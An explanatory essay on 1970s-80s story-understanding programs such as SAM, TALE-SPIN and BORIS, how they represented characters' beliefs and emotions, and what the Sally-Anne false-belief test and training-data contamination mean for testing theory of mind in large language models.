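# What early story-understanding programs teach about testing theory of mind in AI

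## Story-understanding programs and the false-belief test

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, knowledge and feelings to others and to use them to predict or explain behavior. Psychologists have tested apes and children for it since the late 1970s, often with a short story in which one character has a false belief. A few years earlier, AI researchers had started writing programs that read short stories and answered questions about the people in them. The two groups paid each other little attention at the time, but their work belongs together now because researchers give the psychologists' stories to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and disagree about what the right answers prove, a problem the early programs raised in a simpler form.

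### Programs that read stories

In the early 1970s, researchers said a program understood a story if it could answer questions about it. An MIT memo, *Infants in Children Stories* (1972), gives this definition. Such a program, called a *story understander*, turns the sentences into an internal representation, adds facts that the text leaves out, and searches the result to answer questions.

Most of the difficulty in understanding a story lies in adding what the text leaves unstated. *In-Depth Understanding* (Dyer, 1982) gives the example of a man who catches his wife committing adultery and decides that he needs a lawyer. Readers understand this immediately, but they would be confused if he decided that he needed a basketball player, even though the sentence would be just as grammatical. They can follow the first version because they already know about divorce, and a program needs some source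 for that knowledge.

Sometimes the missing facts concern a character's thoughts. *Toward A Model Of Children's Story Comprehension* (Charniak, 1972) gives a two-sentence example. Janet wants Jack's paints. She looks at the picture he is painting and tells him that those paints make it look funny. Presumably she says this to put Jack off the paints so that she can have them. The story states Janet's desire but leaves out the opinion she hopes to plant in Jack, which a reader needs to make sense of her remark. Charniak proposed a model that would work out why Janet said this by relating the story to stored knowledge of the world, generating and trying to answer further questions as it went along.

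Stored knowledge creates a new problem because a program has no obvious point at which to stop drawing inferences from it. The early program MARGIE drew every inference it could from a sentence, and each inference led to more. As a result, Dyer reports, it had great difficulty with anything longer than one sentence. At Yale, the computer scientist Schank and the psychologist Abelson offered a partial remedy in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (1975). They introduced the *script*, a stored sequence of the usual events in a familiar situation, with standard roles and props. In Bower's (1979) summary of the theory, each person has hundreds of scripts for situations such as riding a bus, visiting a dentist and asking for directions.

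The standard example of a script is a restaurant meal, which the program SAM (Script Applier Mechanism) used to understand stories. In a story from *What Makes SAM Run?* (Lehnert, 1975), John goes to a restaurant, gets a menu from the hostess, orders lobster, leaves a large tip and goes. When asked what John ate, SAM answered "Lobster", although the story never mentions him eating. SAM had matched each sentence to a step in its restaurant script and filled in the steps the story left out. In the script, eating comes between ordering and tipping, and diners normally eat what they order.

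SAM answered "why" questions using a small tree of goals that belonged to the script. Eating was at the top, the main stages of the visit, such as ordering and paying, were below it, and minor acts, such as getting a menu, were at the bottom. When asked about a minor act, SAM answered with the next main stage. For example, when asked why the hostess gave John a menu, it answered that John could then order. SAM was looking up the answer rather than showing insight into the hostess, and the lookup worked only from the diner's point of view. Lehnert points out that from the waiter's point of view, the reason for bringing John the check might simply be that it is part of the job.

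No stock of scripts could cover every story, and SAM's was tiny. In *Plans*, a chapter of their 1977 book, Schank and Abelson grant that a script would work perfectly well for being pulled over by a policeman for speeding. But people also handle situations they have never been in, so they must have more general knowledge of how to get what they want.

Robert Wilensky's program PAM (1978) worked from this kind of knowledge. In the example Dyer gives, Willa is hungry, picks up the Michelin Guide and gets into her car. Hardly anyone has a script for that. PAM connected the events through facts about goals and plans:

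1. Hunger gives Willa the goal of eating.
2. One plan for eating is to go to a restaurant.
3. The Michelin Guide tells her where restaurants are.
4. One plan for getting somewhere is to drive.

PAM treated an action as explained once it found a plan that contained the action and suited the character's goals. This meant attributing a desire to Willa, which SAM's fixed sequence did not require, but it involved very little about her beliefs. As long as Willa is right about guidebooks and roads, a program can explain her actions using its own facts about guidebooks and roads.

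Other programs from the same laboratory used this machinery differently. James Meehan's TALE-SPIN used planning to generate stories, giving characters problems and narrating their attempts to solve them. For example, Joe Bear is hungry, so he walks to a tree to ask Irving Bird where there is some honey. Gerald DeJong's FRUMP skimmed news-agency stories using more than fifty "sketchy" scripts for events such as earthquakes and kidnappings, and printed a summary of each story. BORIS, the subject of Dyer's thesis, read only a few complicated stories but read them closely, combining scripts with goals, emotions, social relationships and some inference about what each character knew.

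| Program | Date | Builder | Task | Main stored knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's story model | 1972 | Charniak, MIT | Answer questions about children's stories | Everyday facts |
| SAM | 1975 | Schank's group, Yale | Paraphrase, summarise and answer questions | Scripts |
| TALE-SPIN | mid-1970s | Meehan, Yale | Make up stories | Goals, plans, relationships |
| PAM | 1978 | Wilensky, Yale | Explain what characters do | Goals and plans |
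| FRUMP | 1979 | DeJong, Yale | Summarise news stories | Sketchy scripts |
| BORIS | 1982 | Dyer, Yale | Answer questions about complex stories | All of the above kinds, plus emotions |

Five of the six came from one laboratory and shared its theory, so they are better read as one research programme than as six independent results.

Lehnert's 1975 paper also contains a story that SAM's rules did not cover. John orders a hamburger, the waiter drops it on the floor on the way from the kitchen, and John eats it and leaves. Lehnert's answer to why he ate it is that he must not have known it had been dropped. To reach that answer, a reader has to avoid the assumption, usually made without noticing, that John knows what the reader knows. Lehnert put this among the answers that scripts could not supply, and she described the general problem of explaining such surprises as far from resolved.

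John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, asked for something similar in 1976. He took a newspaper report of a robbery, in which two men pushed a furniture salesman down an elevator shaft, and listed questions that a program should be able to answer about it, including whether the salesman knew the robbery was coming and whether he knew about it afterward. Mueller (1999), in *Prospects for in-depth story understanding by computer*, reprinted the list and judged it still beyond any program of the day.

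### The false-belief test

Psychologists came to the same gap by studying animal behaviour. In 1978 David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind, naming the ability. They showed Sarah, an adult chimpanzee, short films of a person in difficulty, such as reaching for bananas that hung too high, then let her choose between photographs, one of which showed a solution. She usually chose that one. Premack and Woodruff suggested that she saw the person as wanting something and knowing how to get it.

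Sarah might instead have picked what she would have done herself, or an object she associated with the scene, without considering the person's mind. Several philosophers who commented on the paper, including Daniel Dennett, saw that no experiment of this design could settle the matter. When a person's beliefs are true, an observer who knows the facts and ignores the beliefs will make the same predictions as an observer who attends to the beliefs. Their predictions differ only when the person is wrong. Dennett gave the example of a puppet show in which Punch is about to throw a box over a cliff, thinking that Judy is inside. The children squeal with delight because they have seen her climb out. Their delight makes sense only if they are keeping track of what Punch thinks.

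Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned this into an experiment for children in 1983. In the story, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in one cupboard and goes out. While he is away, his mother moves it to another. The children had to show where Maxi would look when he came back. None of the three-year-olds consistently pointed to the first cupboard, but a little over half of the children between four and six did, as did most of the older ones. This was the first *false-belief task*, a test of whether someone can predict what another person will think or do when that person's belief no longer matches the facts.

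The version that most later work borrows comes from Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith, who acted it out with two dolls in 1985:

1. Sally has a basket and Anne has a box.
2. Sally puts her marble in the basket and leaves.
3. While Sally is away, Anne takes the marble out of the basket and puts it in the box.
4. Sally comes back and wants her marble.

The test question is where Sally will look. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move. The experimenters also asked where the marble really was and where it had been at first. These control questions identify children who might say "box" because they have forgotten where the marble started, or "basket" because they missed the move and think the marble is still there. In the 1985 study, 16 of the 20 autistic children failed the test question while answering the controls correctly. About 85 per cent of the typically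 developing preschoolers passed the test question.

Even with the controls, a single question is weak evidence. There are two containers, so a guess is right half the time. A child who understands what Sally believes can also answer wrongly because they misunderstand the question, perhaps thinking it means where Sally ought to look.

Researchers classify such questions by how many beliefs are nested in them. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of tests for such models, uses Sally's marble to explain the terms. "Where will Sally look for her marble?" concerns a *first-order* belief, what Sally believes about the world. "Where does Anne think Sally will look?" concerns a *second-order* belief, what Anne believes that Sally believes. In the original story, both answers are the basket, so someone could get the second question right by repeating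 the first answer. The answers differ if Sally watches through the window while Anne, unaware of her, moves the marble. Sally will then look in the box, but Anne will expect her to look in the basket.

### When the answer is already in the training data

A large language model is a program that takes a text and computes the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. Its behaviour depends on billions of internal numbers, which its developers set by training it to predict an enormous body of text and then, usually, to be a useful assistant. Nobody writes it a restaurant script or a table of which character knows what. If something inside it serves the same purpose, it arose in training and researchers have to search for it, whereas Lehnert could print the rule that produced SAM's answer about the menu.

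The training text also creates a problem that Wimmer and Perner hardly had to consider. Sally and Anne appear in textbooks, research papers and countless web pages, very often with the correct answer and an explanation of it. When a model's training data contains test material, which is called *training-data contamination*, a right answer may reflect recall. According to Chen and colleagues, most recent tests for language models derive from well-known psychological tasks such as this one. Some test-builders have responded by writing every item from scratch, as was done for ToMBench, a 2024 test. This avoids copied items but does less about familiar plots, since a new story in which a colleague moves somebody's phone from a drawer to a shelf still has the same plot as Sally and Anne.

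A test that uses a familiar plot can often be passed with a *shortcut*, a surface regularity that yields the right answer without the reasoning the test is meant to measure. The rule "name the place where the object was first" gives the right answer for both the Sally-Anne story (the basket) and the Maxi story (the first cupboard), with no reference to what anyone saw. It fails if Sally stays in the room and watches. The early programs' showcase answers could be doubted for the same reason. A one-line program that answers "What did John eat?" with the first food after the word "ordered" gets the lobster right. It fails on another of Lehnert's examples, in which John orders a hotdog, learns that there are none and orders a hamburger instead. SAM did more than this one-line program, but the lobster answer alone was not enough to show it.

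Psychologists call this a problem of *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. Validity depends on who is taking the test as well as on the test itself. A four-year-old has probably met few stories like Sally's, and nobody has drilled her on the answers, so it is fairly reasonable to assume that she answers "the basket" by thinking about Sally. That assumption is much weaker for a system whose training data may include the story, its variants and forty years of commentary. This is one reason the literature that Chen and colleagues survey is so divided, with some researchers seeing promising signs of theory of mind in language models and others calling the same abilities superficial and unstable.

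A program can answer "basket" in the false-belief test by applying a rule about first locations or by keeping a record of what Sally has and has not seen. The answer alone therefore does not show that the program tracks minds.

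## Program descriptions: how characters' beliefs were represented

The people who built the early story programs published their designs, sometimes down to individual rules. A reader can therefore check whether a program's design includes a record of what each character believes, rather than relying only on the program's answers.

To represent Sally's false belief, a program must store both that the marble is in the box and that Sally thinks it is in the basket, without either entry overwriting the other. It also needs a rule for deciding which events change what Sally believes, since she should learn of only some of them. Designs from the 1970s and 1980s differ considerably on both points. The fullest working treatment was in TALE-SPIN, a program that generated stories about hungry bears and other characters.

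### Belief and deceit in TALE-SPIN

James Meehan described TALE-SPIN in his Yale thesis, *The Metanovel* (1976), and in a shorter conference paper a year later. The program wrote stories by simulating a small world and reporting what happened in it. The thesis lists social rules and techniques for acquiring information among the kinds of knowledge the program used, and both involve what characters believe about one another.

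Noah Wardrip-Fruin, a digital media scholar, later examined the thesis in *EP 5.2* (2008), part of a book he was drafting online. He reports that the program labelled every fact in memory with whoever believed it. Facts that were true in the story had the system's own label, and each fact was also marked as current or old. The program could therefore store "There is honey in the tree" as Joe Bear's belief without listing it among the system's own facts. Ryan, in *Story generation then and now*, uses this case to explain why plans fail in TALE-SPIN. Joe goes to the tree because he believes there is honey in it, and he finds none. Joe has a false belief, as Sally does when she reaches into her basket.

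Labels could also go around other labels. Wardrip-Fruin's example is Arthur Bear knowing that George Bird thinks him an idiot. Meehan's notation for this takes four lines of brackets, but in a modern shorthand it comes to

believes(Arthur, believes(George, intelligence(Arthur) = −9))

on a scale from −10 to 10. This is a second-order belief, and nothing in the notation rules out a third layer.

For Arthur and George there were four entries about liking alone: whether Arthur likes George, whether Arthur thinks George likes him, and the same two from George's side. Characters used such beliefs in planning. *Story Generation After TALE-SPIN* (Dehn, 1981) gives an example in which Joe Bear wants a favour from Irving Bird. If Joe believes they are friends, he asks outright. If he believes they are on cooler terms, he feels obliged to offer something in return, such as a worm. Joe's choice depends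 on his belief about Irving, which may be wrong.

One story in the thesis uses nearly all of this machinery. Arthur is hungry and knows of no honey. He thinks George likes him, so he walks to George's tree and asks where there is some. Before George replies, the program works out what would follow if he answered:

1. Arthur will think that George has told him where some honey is.
2. Arthur will believe that George believes it.
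3. Arthur will believe it himself.
4. Arthur will plan to eat the honey.

The program then draws further inferences from each of these, looking for one in which George ends up happy or sad. It finds none, so George has no selfish reason to answer or to refuse.

George then lies to Arthur. Wardrip-Fruin explains in *EP 5.5* (2008) that this is closer to a bug than to the malice it resembles. The program asks the user how kind George is, the user answers "somewhat", and George decides to reply out of kindness. But the procedure that carries out the reply never receives this motive. It separately asks the user whether George feels deceptive towards Arthur, and the user answers "a lot", so George lies even though he chose to reply out of kindness.

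The program handles the lie much better. It invents Ivan Bee, whose honey is in a hive in a redwood tree in a valley. The tree and the valley become real places in the story. At first the bee, the hive and the honey exist only in George's memory, though he does not believe in them. The program then asks the user how far Arthur trusts George. The answer "a little" is enough, so the program adds the bee, the hive and the honey to Arthur's beliefs.

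Arthur goes to the redwood and finds no bee. He concludes that George lied to him, so he now distrusts George and likes him somewhat less. He still believes Ivan exists and gives up only the belief that he knows where Ivan is. Since there is nobody else to ask, he goes back to George. This is more than the Sally-Anne story requires, because Arthur acts on a false belief that someone gave him deliberately, then corrects only the part that the evidence contradicts.

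George's lie and Arthur's false belief depended partly on the user, who told the program how deceptive George was and how far Arthur trusted him. The program kept track of what each character believed and worked out what they would do as a result.

A TALE-SPIN character could be wrong about honey or about George's feelings, but not about his own feelings. Meehan wrote that "John loves Mary" was shorthand for "John believes that he loves Mary", and he doubted that it meant anything to say that John loves her without believing so. Wardrip-Fruin replies that a majority of romantic novels and films depend on that situation. He traces this limit to the program's concern with planning. A love that John is unaware of cannot figure in his plans, so the program did not need to represent it.

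### Two failed tales

Meehan also published stories that went wrong while he was building the program. He called them "mis-spun tales", and two of them concern what characters know.

In one story generated by Meehan's program, Henry Ant is thirsty and walks to the river bank, where his good friend Bill Bird is sitting. Henry slips, falls in and drowns because he is unable to call for help. Bill does nothing, because in that version of the program a character learned that another was present only if somebody spoke. After Meehan added a rule that characters notice changes of location near them, Bill saved Henry.

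The Sally-Anne story also depends on this rule. If the rule covers a marble as well as an ant, then when Anne moves the marble, the beliefs of everyone in the room change, but those of Sally, who has left, do not. Without the rule, Sally would still think the marble was in the basket, but she would think so even if she had stayed and watched Anne move it.

In the other tale, Joe Bear asks Irving Bird where to find some honey. Irving refuses to tell him, so Joe offers him a worm, and Irving agrees. Joe does not know where to find a worm, so he asks Irving, who refuses to tell him until Joe offers him a worm, and the loop repeats forever. Joe cannot see that he already has the goal of finding a worm. Meehan fixed this by having the program check a character's existing goals before adding a new one. The program also kept a record of failed goals and the reasons they failed.

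Wardrip-Fruin points out that the failed tales are better known than anything the finished program produced, and Montfort and Kusnick also find in *Off the Beaten Plot* that discussions of TALE-SPIN very often mention them. It would be unfair to judge the finished program by these tales, because Meehan had repaired the faults behind them, but they are useful for showing that Bill's concern for his friend, which looks like one ability, required several rules. The program had handled friendship for some time before anyone saw that it could not handle characters noticing things.

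### When the output hides the reasoning

Readers of a finished TALE-SPIN story would learn very little about deliberations like George's, because Mumble, the separate program that turned the contents of memory into English, left them out. Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 5.4*, quotes a similar story from the thesis, in which Tom offers Wilma Bird a worm if she will tell him where some berries are. The next sentence is "Wilma was inclined to lie to Tom." TALE-SPIN probably worked through several layers of what Tom would believe and do before producing that sentence, but it could have produced the same sentence after picking an answer at random.

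Wardrip-Fruin uses the term "Tale-Spin effect" for cases where a complicated process looks simple from the outside. Using Tale-Spin for longer does not reveal the process, because users only choose from menus and cannot probe what lies behind them.

Wardrip-Fruin contrasts it with the better-known ELIZA effect, in which a simple process looks complicated. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA in the mid-1960s, and its most famous script imitated a psychotherapist. In the exchange reproduced in *EP 2.2* (Wardrip-Fruin, 2008), a user types that her boyfriend made her come there, and ELIZA returns her sentence with the pronouns changed. When she mentions her mother, it prints a request to hear more about her family. ELIZA produced these seemingly attentive replies by matching words and filling in templates, and it kept no model of the boyfriend or his beliefs. Users can discover this by playing with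 the program for a while, as Wardrip-Fruin recalls doing as a teenager (*EP 2.3*, 2008).

Ryan describes a verbose mode in TALE-SPIN that listed what each character knew, including such facts as "John thought that Arthur liked him." The output is very dull, with many lines about bees who know that they are in their beehives, but it shows that the program represented characters' beliefs. In a comment that Ryan quotes, Meehan says that the printed sentences show "just a tiny fraction of what the program really knows". But a list of beliefs does not show how a character arrived at them, and Wardrip-Fruin found no account of the multi-level speculation in any Mumble story.

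A program's output can therefore mislead in both directions, so it helps to look at its design. However, the original TALE-SPIN program appears to be lost. Meehan published a simplified teaching version, Micro-Talespin, in 1981, and the Electronic Literature Organization (ELO) hosts a 1992 translation of it. As far as Wardrip-Fruin remembers, the simplification removed the multi-level speculation. The evidence for this speculation, the most interesting part of the program, is Meehan's own description and the traces he chose to print.

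### Hansel's secret and the problem of shared beliefs

George's lie to Arthur is simple by the standards of fairy tales. "Interacting Plans", a 1978 paper by Bertram Bruce and Denis Newman, analysed part of *Hansel and Gretel* in which the deceived party deceives the deceivers. The paper proposed a notation for several characters' plans and the beliefs that connect them, but did not describe a working program.

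The parents mean to abandon the children in the forest, but they pretend the family is going to fetch wood. Bruce and Newman call the wood-fetching a *virtual plan*, one that people act out so that somebody else will believe in it. It fails because Hansel has overheard his parents in the night. He then puts on his own act, walking along as if he believed them and stopping now and then to drop a pebble. When his father asks why he is lagging behind, he says he is looking at his white cat on the roof.

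A program that stored only first-order beliefs could record that Hansel knows what his parents are planning, but it could not explain his remark about the cat. He makes the remark so that his parents will keep thinking he trusts them. To represent this, the program has to store the parents' false belief about what Hansel believes, and also that Hansel knows it is false. Ryan uses the term "virtual plan" for the false offer a telephone scammer makes, and says that this kind of embedding of beliefs usually stops at three levels.

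Writing all these beliefs down soon becomes impractical. Hansel's father believes that forests contain trees, that Hansel believes this too, and many other things that no storyteller would mention. TALE-SPIN had to store such beliefs one by one, which was manageable for a few animals in a valley. Ryan notes that without the entry "Tom knew that Tom was in his beehive", Tom Bee would not know where he was.

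In a 1983 paper, "Beliefs, Points of View, and Multiple Environments", Yorick Wilks and Janusz Bien suggested that a program could construct each point of view when it needs one instead of storing them all in advance. By default, the program assumes that other people share its beliefs unless it has evidence to the contrary. To work out what John thinks about forests, it copies its own beliefs about forests into a temporary set for John, then changes them wherever it has information that John thinks otherwise. To work out what John thinks Mary thinks, it repeats the process, starting from John's set.

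Wilks later developed the idea with Afzal Ballim in ViewGen, a program meant to understand dialogue. ViewGen made an exception for beliefs that are not widely shared, such as a doctor's specialist knowledge. It attributed those to another person only if it had evidence that the person held them.

Wilks and Bien's default is the reverse of TALE-SPIN's. Their John knows everything stored in the program unless there is evidence that he doesn't, whereas a TALE-SPIN character knows nothing until the program gives him a belief. Wilks and Bien's assumption is usually better, because people agree about nearly everything that matters to understanding a conversation. The false-belief test, however, concerns the exceptions. The program has stored the fact that the marble is in the box, so by default Sally knows it too, which is the mistake three-year-olds make. But Sally put the marble in the basket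 herself, which is evidence that she believes it is still there. The program will answer "basket" if it has kept that earlier belief, which blocks the default, but "box" if it has kept only the marble's current position.

Lehnert's story about the dropped hamburger is harder. John had no earlier belief about whether his hamburger had been on the floor, so nothing blocks the default, and the program will assume that he knows. The only evidence against this is that he eats the hamburger. The program would have to detect that eating it is odd for someone who knows, and then retract that assumption.

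### The four knowledge rules in BORIS

BORIS, the Yale program that read a few stories closely, came several years after TALE-SPIN and dealt with far more complicated human situations, but it stored less about belief. Dyer states in section 9.6 of his thesis that it "does not maintain separate models of the knowledge states of each character". No single place in memory held everything that characters such as Richard or Paul knew.

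When BORIS needed to know whether a character knew something, it worked it out from other records. Some of these were records of communication, such as letters, phone calls and conversations. The rest were the links that BORIS built between goals, plans and events while reading. Four rules drew conclusions from these links:

1. rk.1: If an event gave a character a goal, the character probably knows that the event occurred.
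2. rk.2: If an event thwarted a character's goal, the character probably knows that the event occurred.
3. rk.3: If a character carried out a plan to bring about an event, the character probably knows that the event occurred.
4. rk.4: If a character carried out a plan that depends on having some information, the character probably knows that information.

Dyer illustrates rk.4 with a story in which Paul puts his phone number in a letter to Richard, and Richard rings him. Readers often could not remember afterwards whether Paul had given Richard the number, but they worked out that Richard must have had it because he had made the call. Dyer also cites experiments by John Black in which people remembered the actions in a story better than the states of affairs. BORIS likewise stored actions and reconstructed what characters knew. This is a reasonable model of human memory, and it saves a lot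 of storage.

All four rules conclude that somebody knows something, and none concludes that a character does not know something or believes something false.

The Sally-Anne story shows why this matters. Applying the rules to it by hand, rather than running BORIS, requires assumptions about how the program would have represented the story. Suppose that Sally's goal is to get her marble back, and that Anne thwarts that goal by moving the marble.

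- By rk.3, Anne knows that the marble has moved, because she moved it. This is correct.
- By rk.2, Sally probably knows it as well, because the move thwarted her goal. This is wrong, and it leads to the answer "box".
- rk.1 does not apply, since the move is not what makes Sally want her marble.
- rk.4 does not apply until Sally does something, and the test asks for a prediction before she does.

Perhaps Anne has thwarted only Sally's plan and not her goal, since Sally can still get the marble if she looks in the box. If the story is represented that way, rk.2 does not apply either, and BORIS has no basis for inferring that Sally knows about the move. It would avoid the wrong answer, but it still could not derive the right one because it has no entry for where Sally thinks the marble is.

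In most stories rk.2 works well. In another of Dyer's examples, a waitress spills Coke on George, and George certainly knows about it. The rule even works for Sally eventually, since she will discover that the marble is gone when she looks in the basket. But the rule does not specify when she knows. BORIS attached no explicit times to events. It inferred their order from goals, plans and settings, as Dyer argues people do. The false-belief question is about the interval between the marble being moved and Sally finding out, which rk.2 does not distinguish from the rest of the story.

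While reading, BORIS built a map of the settings in a story, recording who was in each one and who contacted whom. For the Sally-Anne story, this map could have shown that Sally was elsewhere when Anne moved the marble, but the four rules don't use it. A version of rk.2 that applied only to characters who were present, or who heard about the event from somebody, would have stopped BORIS from inferring that Sally knew the marble had moved. Dyer would still have needed to add a way to represent her belief that it was where she left it.

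BORIS came closest to representing such a belief in a story about a divorce. George's lawyer, David, tells him not to worry, because the judge will award him the case on learning that his wife has been unfaithful. The judge awards it to the wife. BORIS stored David's reasoning under David's name and marked its outcome as expected, so that it would not conclude that George had actually won. When Dyer asked why David had reassured George, BORIS answered that David believed the judge would award the case to George. This is a particular character's false belief. But it is a prediction, which BORIS could keep apart from the facts by its "expected" status, and David states it in the story, whereas Sally never says where she thinks her marble is.

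### A kidnapping that did not happen

KIDNAP-0, a story in Dyer's appendix, is about a false belief throughout, although he does not present it that way. John is at a party when his wife, Mary, phones to say that a stranger has called her and claimed to have kidnapped their daughter, Susan. John tells Mary to keep off the phone and drives home. As he walks in, the phone rings, but it is only Mary's friend Karen. John tells her that Mary is out and hangs up. He and Mary are discussing whether to call the police when Susan comes in from a gymnastics meet, which shows that the kidnapping was a hoax.

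Dyer asked BORIS whether Karen was upset. It answered that she was not, because she did not know about Susan's kidnapping. The answer is right about Karen, and impressive, since the story never mentions what she knows. The four rules alone cannot have produced it, because they can only be used to infer that someone does know something. Presumably BORIS searched for a link between Karen and the news, found none and concluded that she did not know.

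The answer about John is not as good. BORIS answered that John left the party because he was worried about Susan. When asked why he was worried, it answered "SUSAN WAS KIDNAPPED". In fact, John was worried because he mistakenly believed that she had been kidnapped.

How serious this is depends on when Dyer asked the question, since a human reader might give the same answer halfway through the story. The appendix prints the whole story and then a single list of questions, which seems to imply that BORIS had read to the end. But Dyer may have condensed this session, KIDNAP-0, as he did the one for another story, DIVORCE-1. His thesis prints the DIVORCE-1 session twice, with the questions after each paragraph in the opening chapter and in a single list in the appendix.

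KIDNAP-0 has two paragraphs, and the questions follow the order of the story. The questions about the party concern the first paragraph, which ends with John telling Mary to wait for him. So BORIS may have answered that Susan was kidnapped before it had read that she was safe. Even if it did, it had read only that a stranger "claimed" to have kidnapped her, and its answer stated the claim as fact.

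The same reasoning makes the answer about Karen look worse. Her phone call and the hoax are both in the second paragraph. If Dyer stopped for questions only at the ends of paragraphs, BORIS had already read that nothing had happened to Susan when it answered that Karen did not know about her kidnapping. The phrase may only be a convenient name for the episode, since Dyer also writes about "Susan's kidnapping" when he discusses how John came to hear of it. But it also suggests that BORIS represented the kidnapping as an event like any other, which John knew about and Karen did not. There is no sign that it represented John as mistaken.

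By the end of the list, BORIS correctly answered that Susan was attending a gymnastics meet and that, when she came home, John was relieved that she was safe. These answers are about where Susan was and how John felt, so they do not show whether BORIS had revised its earlier entry. The list does not include "Was Susan kidnapped?", which would have settled that, or "What did John think had happened to Susan?", which would have been better still.

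Dyer also did not ask where Karen thought Mary was. John told Karen that Mary was out when she was at home with him, deliberately giving Karen a false belief, as George Bird did to Arthur Bear. The question would have been a good test because Karen's answer would differ from the true one.

### Which designs had room for Sally's belief

The older script program SAM did not represent characters' beliefs. Dyer says it could not handle stories in which a character's state of mind leads him to depart from the script, such as the one about the dropped hamburger. According to Dyer, PAM used goals and plans but kept no separate record of beliefs.

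| Design | Where characters' beliefs were | Could it hold Sally's false belief? | Beliefs about others' beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | No separate record | No | No |
| PAM | No separate record in Dyer's account | No | No |
| TALE-SPIN | Each fact labelled with its believers | Yes | Yes |
| Bruce and Newman's notation | In an analysis on paper | Yes | Yes |
| Wilks and Bien's proposal, later ViewGen | In points of view built when needed | Yes, if her earlier belief is on record | Yes |
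| BORIS | Reconstructed from events and conversations | No, though it could hold a character's mistaken prediction | None in the four rules |

A "yes" in the table means that the program's design could represent the belief, not that the program could infer it from a story. TALE-SPIN made up its own world and assigned each character's beliefs itself, often with the user's help, so it never had to infer from "Sally puts her marble in the basket and leaves" what Sally thinks when she comes back. BORIS did have to read its stories, and Dyer spent most of his effort on getting it to do so. To take the Sally-Anne test, a single program would have needed BORIS's ability to read English, extended to cover marbles and baskets, as well as TALE-SPIN's labels and its rule about noticing.

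## Program descriptions: how emotions were explained by goals

BORIS had no separate record of what each character believed, but it represented what characters felt. Earlier story-understanding programs had largely ignored emotions, partly, Dyer suggests, because the stories they read were mostly about actions. But emotions matter in BORIS's divorce story, in which George's lawyer, David, loses the case and then sends him a large bill. A reader has to see why George is furious to understand the point of the story.

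Dyer defined each emotion by what has happened to a person's goals. For example, George wants to keep his money and David's bill threatens that goal, so George is angry with David.

### The AFFECT structure

BORIS represented an emotion with an *AFFECT structure*, which ties a character's emotion to the success, failure or prospect of a goal. It had six components, the last three of them optional:

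| Component | What it records | George and the bill |
|---|---|---|
| State | Positive or negative | Negative |
| Character | Who has the feeling | George |
| Goal situation | What has happened to a goal | His goal of protecting his finances has failed |
| Target | Whom the feeling is directed at | David |
| Intensity | Stronger or weaker than normal | Stronger |
| Expectation | Whether the character expects the outcome or is surprised by it | Not set |

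Most of the information is in the goal situation. Dyer wrote a small dictionary that assigned one to each emotion word. These are some of the entries, in plain English, with X as the person who has the feeling:

| Word | State | Goal situation |
|---|---|---|
| Grateful to Y | Positive | Y made X's goal succeed |
| Angry at Y | Negative | Y made X's goal fail |
| Guilty towards Y | Negative | X made Y's goal fail |
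| Hopeful | Positive | X expects a goal to succeed |
| Worried | Negative | X expects to lose something X wants to keep |
| Relieved | Positive | X was worried, but the loss did not happen |
| Disappointed | Negative | X was hopeful, but the goal failed |

Some entries build on others. Relief contains an earlier worry, for instance, and disappointment an earlier hope.

### From events to emotions and back

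With these definitions BORIS could reason forwards, from an event to a feeling. Early in the divorce story, a waitress accidentally knocks a glass of Coke over George:

1. George's goal of keeping his clothes dry fails.
2. The waitress caused the failure.
3. When one person makes another's goal fail, the victim is angry at the culprit and the culprit feels guilty.
4. George is therefore angry at the waitress, and she feels guilty.

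The story mentions George's annoyance but not the waitress's feelings. When Dyer asked how she felt, BORIS answered that she regretted spilling Coke on George.

BORIS often reached such answers in fewer steps. It stored patterns for common mishaps, each with default feelings for the people involved, and usually reconstructed an emotion from the pattern when a question called for it. The pattern for accidental harm had two roles, which Dyer named the "schlemiel", who causes the harm, and the "schlimazel", who suffers it. By default, the schlemiel is embarrassed and the schlimazel is angry. This is a lookup, like SAM's answer about the menu, but the same pattern covers any accident of this kind, such as spilling a drink on someone or denting their car.

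BORIS could also reason backwards, from a feeling to an event. Suppose a story says, "Ruth opened the letter and was relieved." The entry for relief refers back to worry, so Ruth had expected to lose something she wanted to keep, and she has not lost it. We still don't know whether the letter was about her job, her health or her rent. The main advantage of Dyer's scheme was that it could explain an emotion even when the specific goal was unknown. In the story DIVORCE-1, the scheme helped BORIS work out that the "he" who sounded relieved and grateful after a phone call was the man who needed a lawyer, not the lawyer.

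Emotions can also show which goals a character has. Dyer gives the example "Mary was worried. She was overweight." One of his rules lets BORIS infer that Mary wants to protect her health. If Mary is happy that she is overweight, the rule does not apply and BORIS does not infer this goal.

Storing the positive or negative state separately from its cause was also useful. In another of Dyer's examples, Joe's boss fires him, and Joe goes home and kicks his dog. Joe's bad mood can explain the kick, but the goal situation cannot, because the dog has nothing to do with his job.

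### Why David consoled George

People also have feelings about what happens to others. Dyer's rules for empathy depended on whether two characters were friends or enemies. A friend's failure is upsetting and a friend's success is pleasing, and for enemies it is the other way round. The rules can be used in reverse to infer a relationship from a feeling. If a man gets a letter and the next sentence is "Unfortunately, the news was not good", he probably likes the person who wrote it, but if that sentence begins with "Fortunately" instead, he probably doesn't.

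After the judge sides with George's wife, Ann, David offers George his condolences. Dyer asked BORIS why David consoled George, and his printed trace shows how it found the answer:

1. The word "console" retrieves a definition: one person tells another that he feels bad because the other's goal has failed.
2. BORIS fills in David as the person consoling and George as the sufferer.
3. It searches its memory of the story for a failed goal of George's, and finds his goal of keeping the family possessions.
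4. It answers that George lost the family possessions.

The story doesn't state how the condolences relate to the house and alimony that Ann had wanted, so BORIS had to infer the connection. It inferred nothing about what David knew, but this did no harm because David was in court and heard the verdict.

### Where the scheme was too coarse

A positive or negative state and three levels of intensity (weaker than normal, normal and stronger) do not distinguish many emotions, so the other distinctions have to come from the goal situation. But guilt, embarrassment and regret share one entry, because in all three someone has made another person's goal fail. According to Dyer, guilt suggests that the victim may not know yet, embarrassment that other people saw, and regret that the culprit may try to make amends. A program therefore needs to know what other people know to tell guilt from embarrassment,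 and this was BORIS's weak point.

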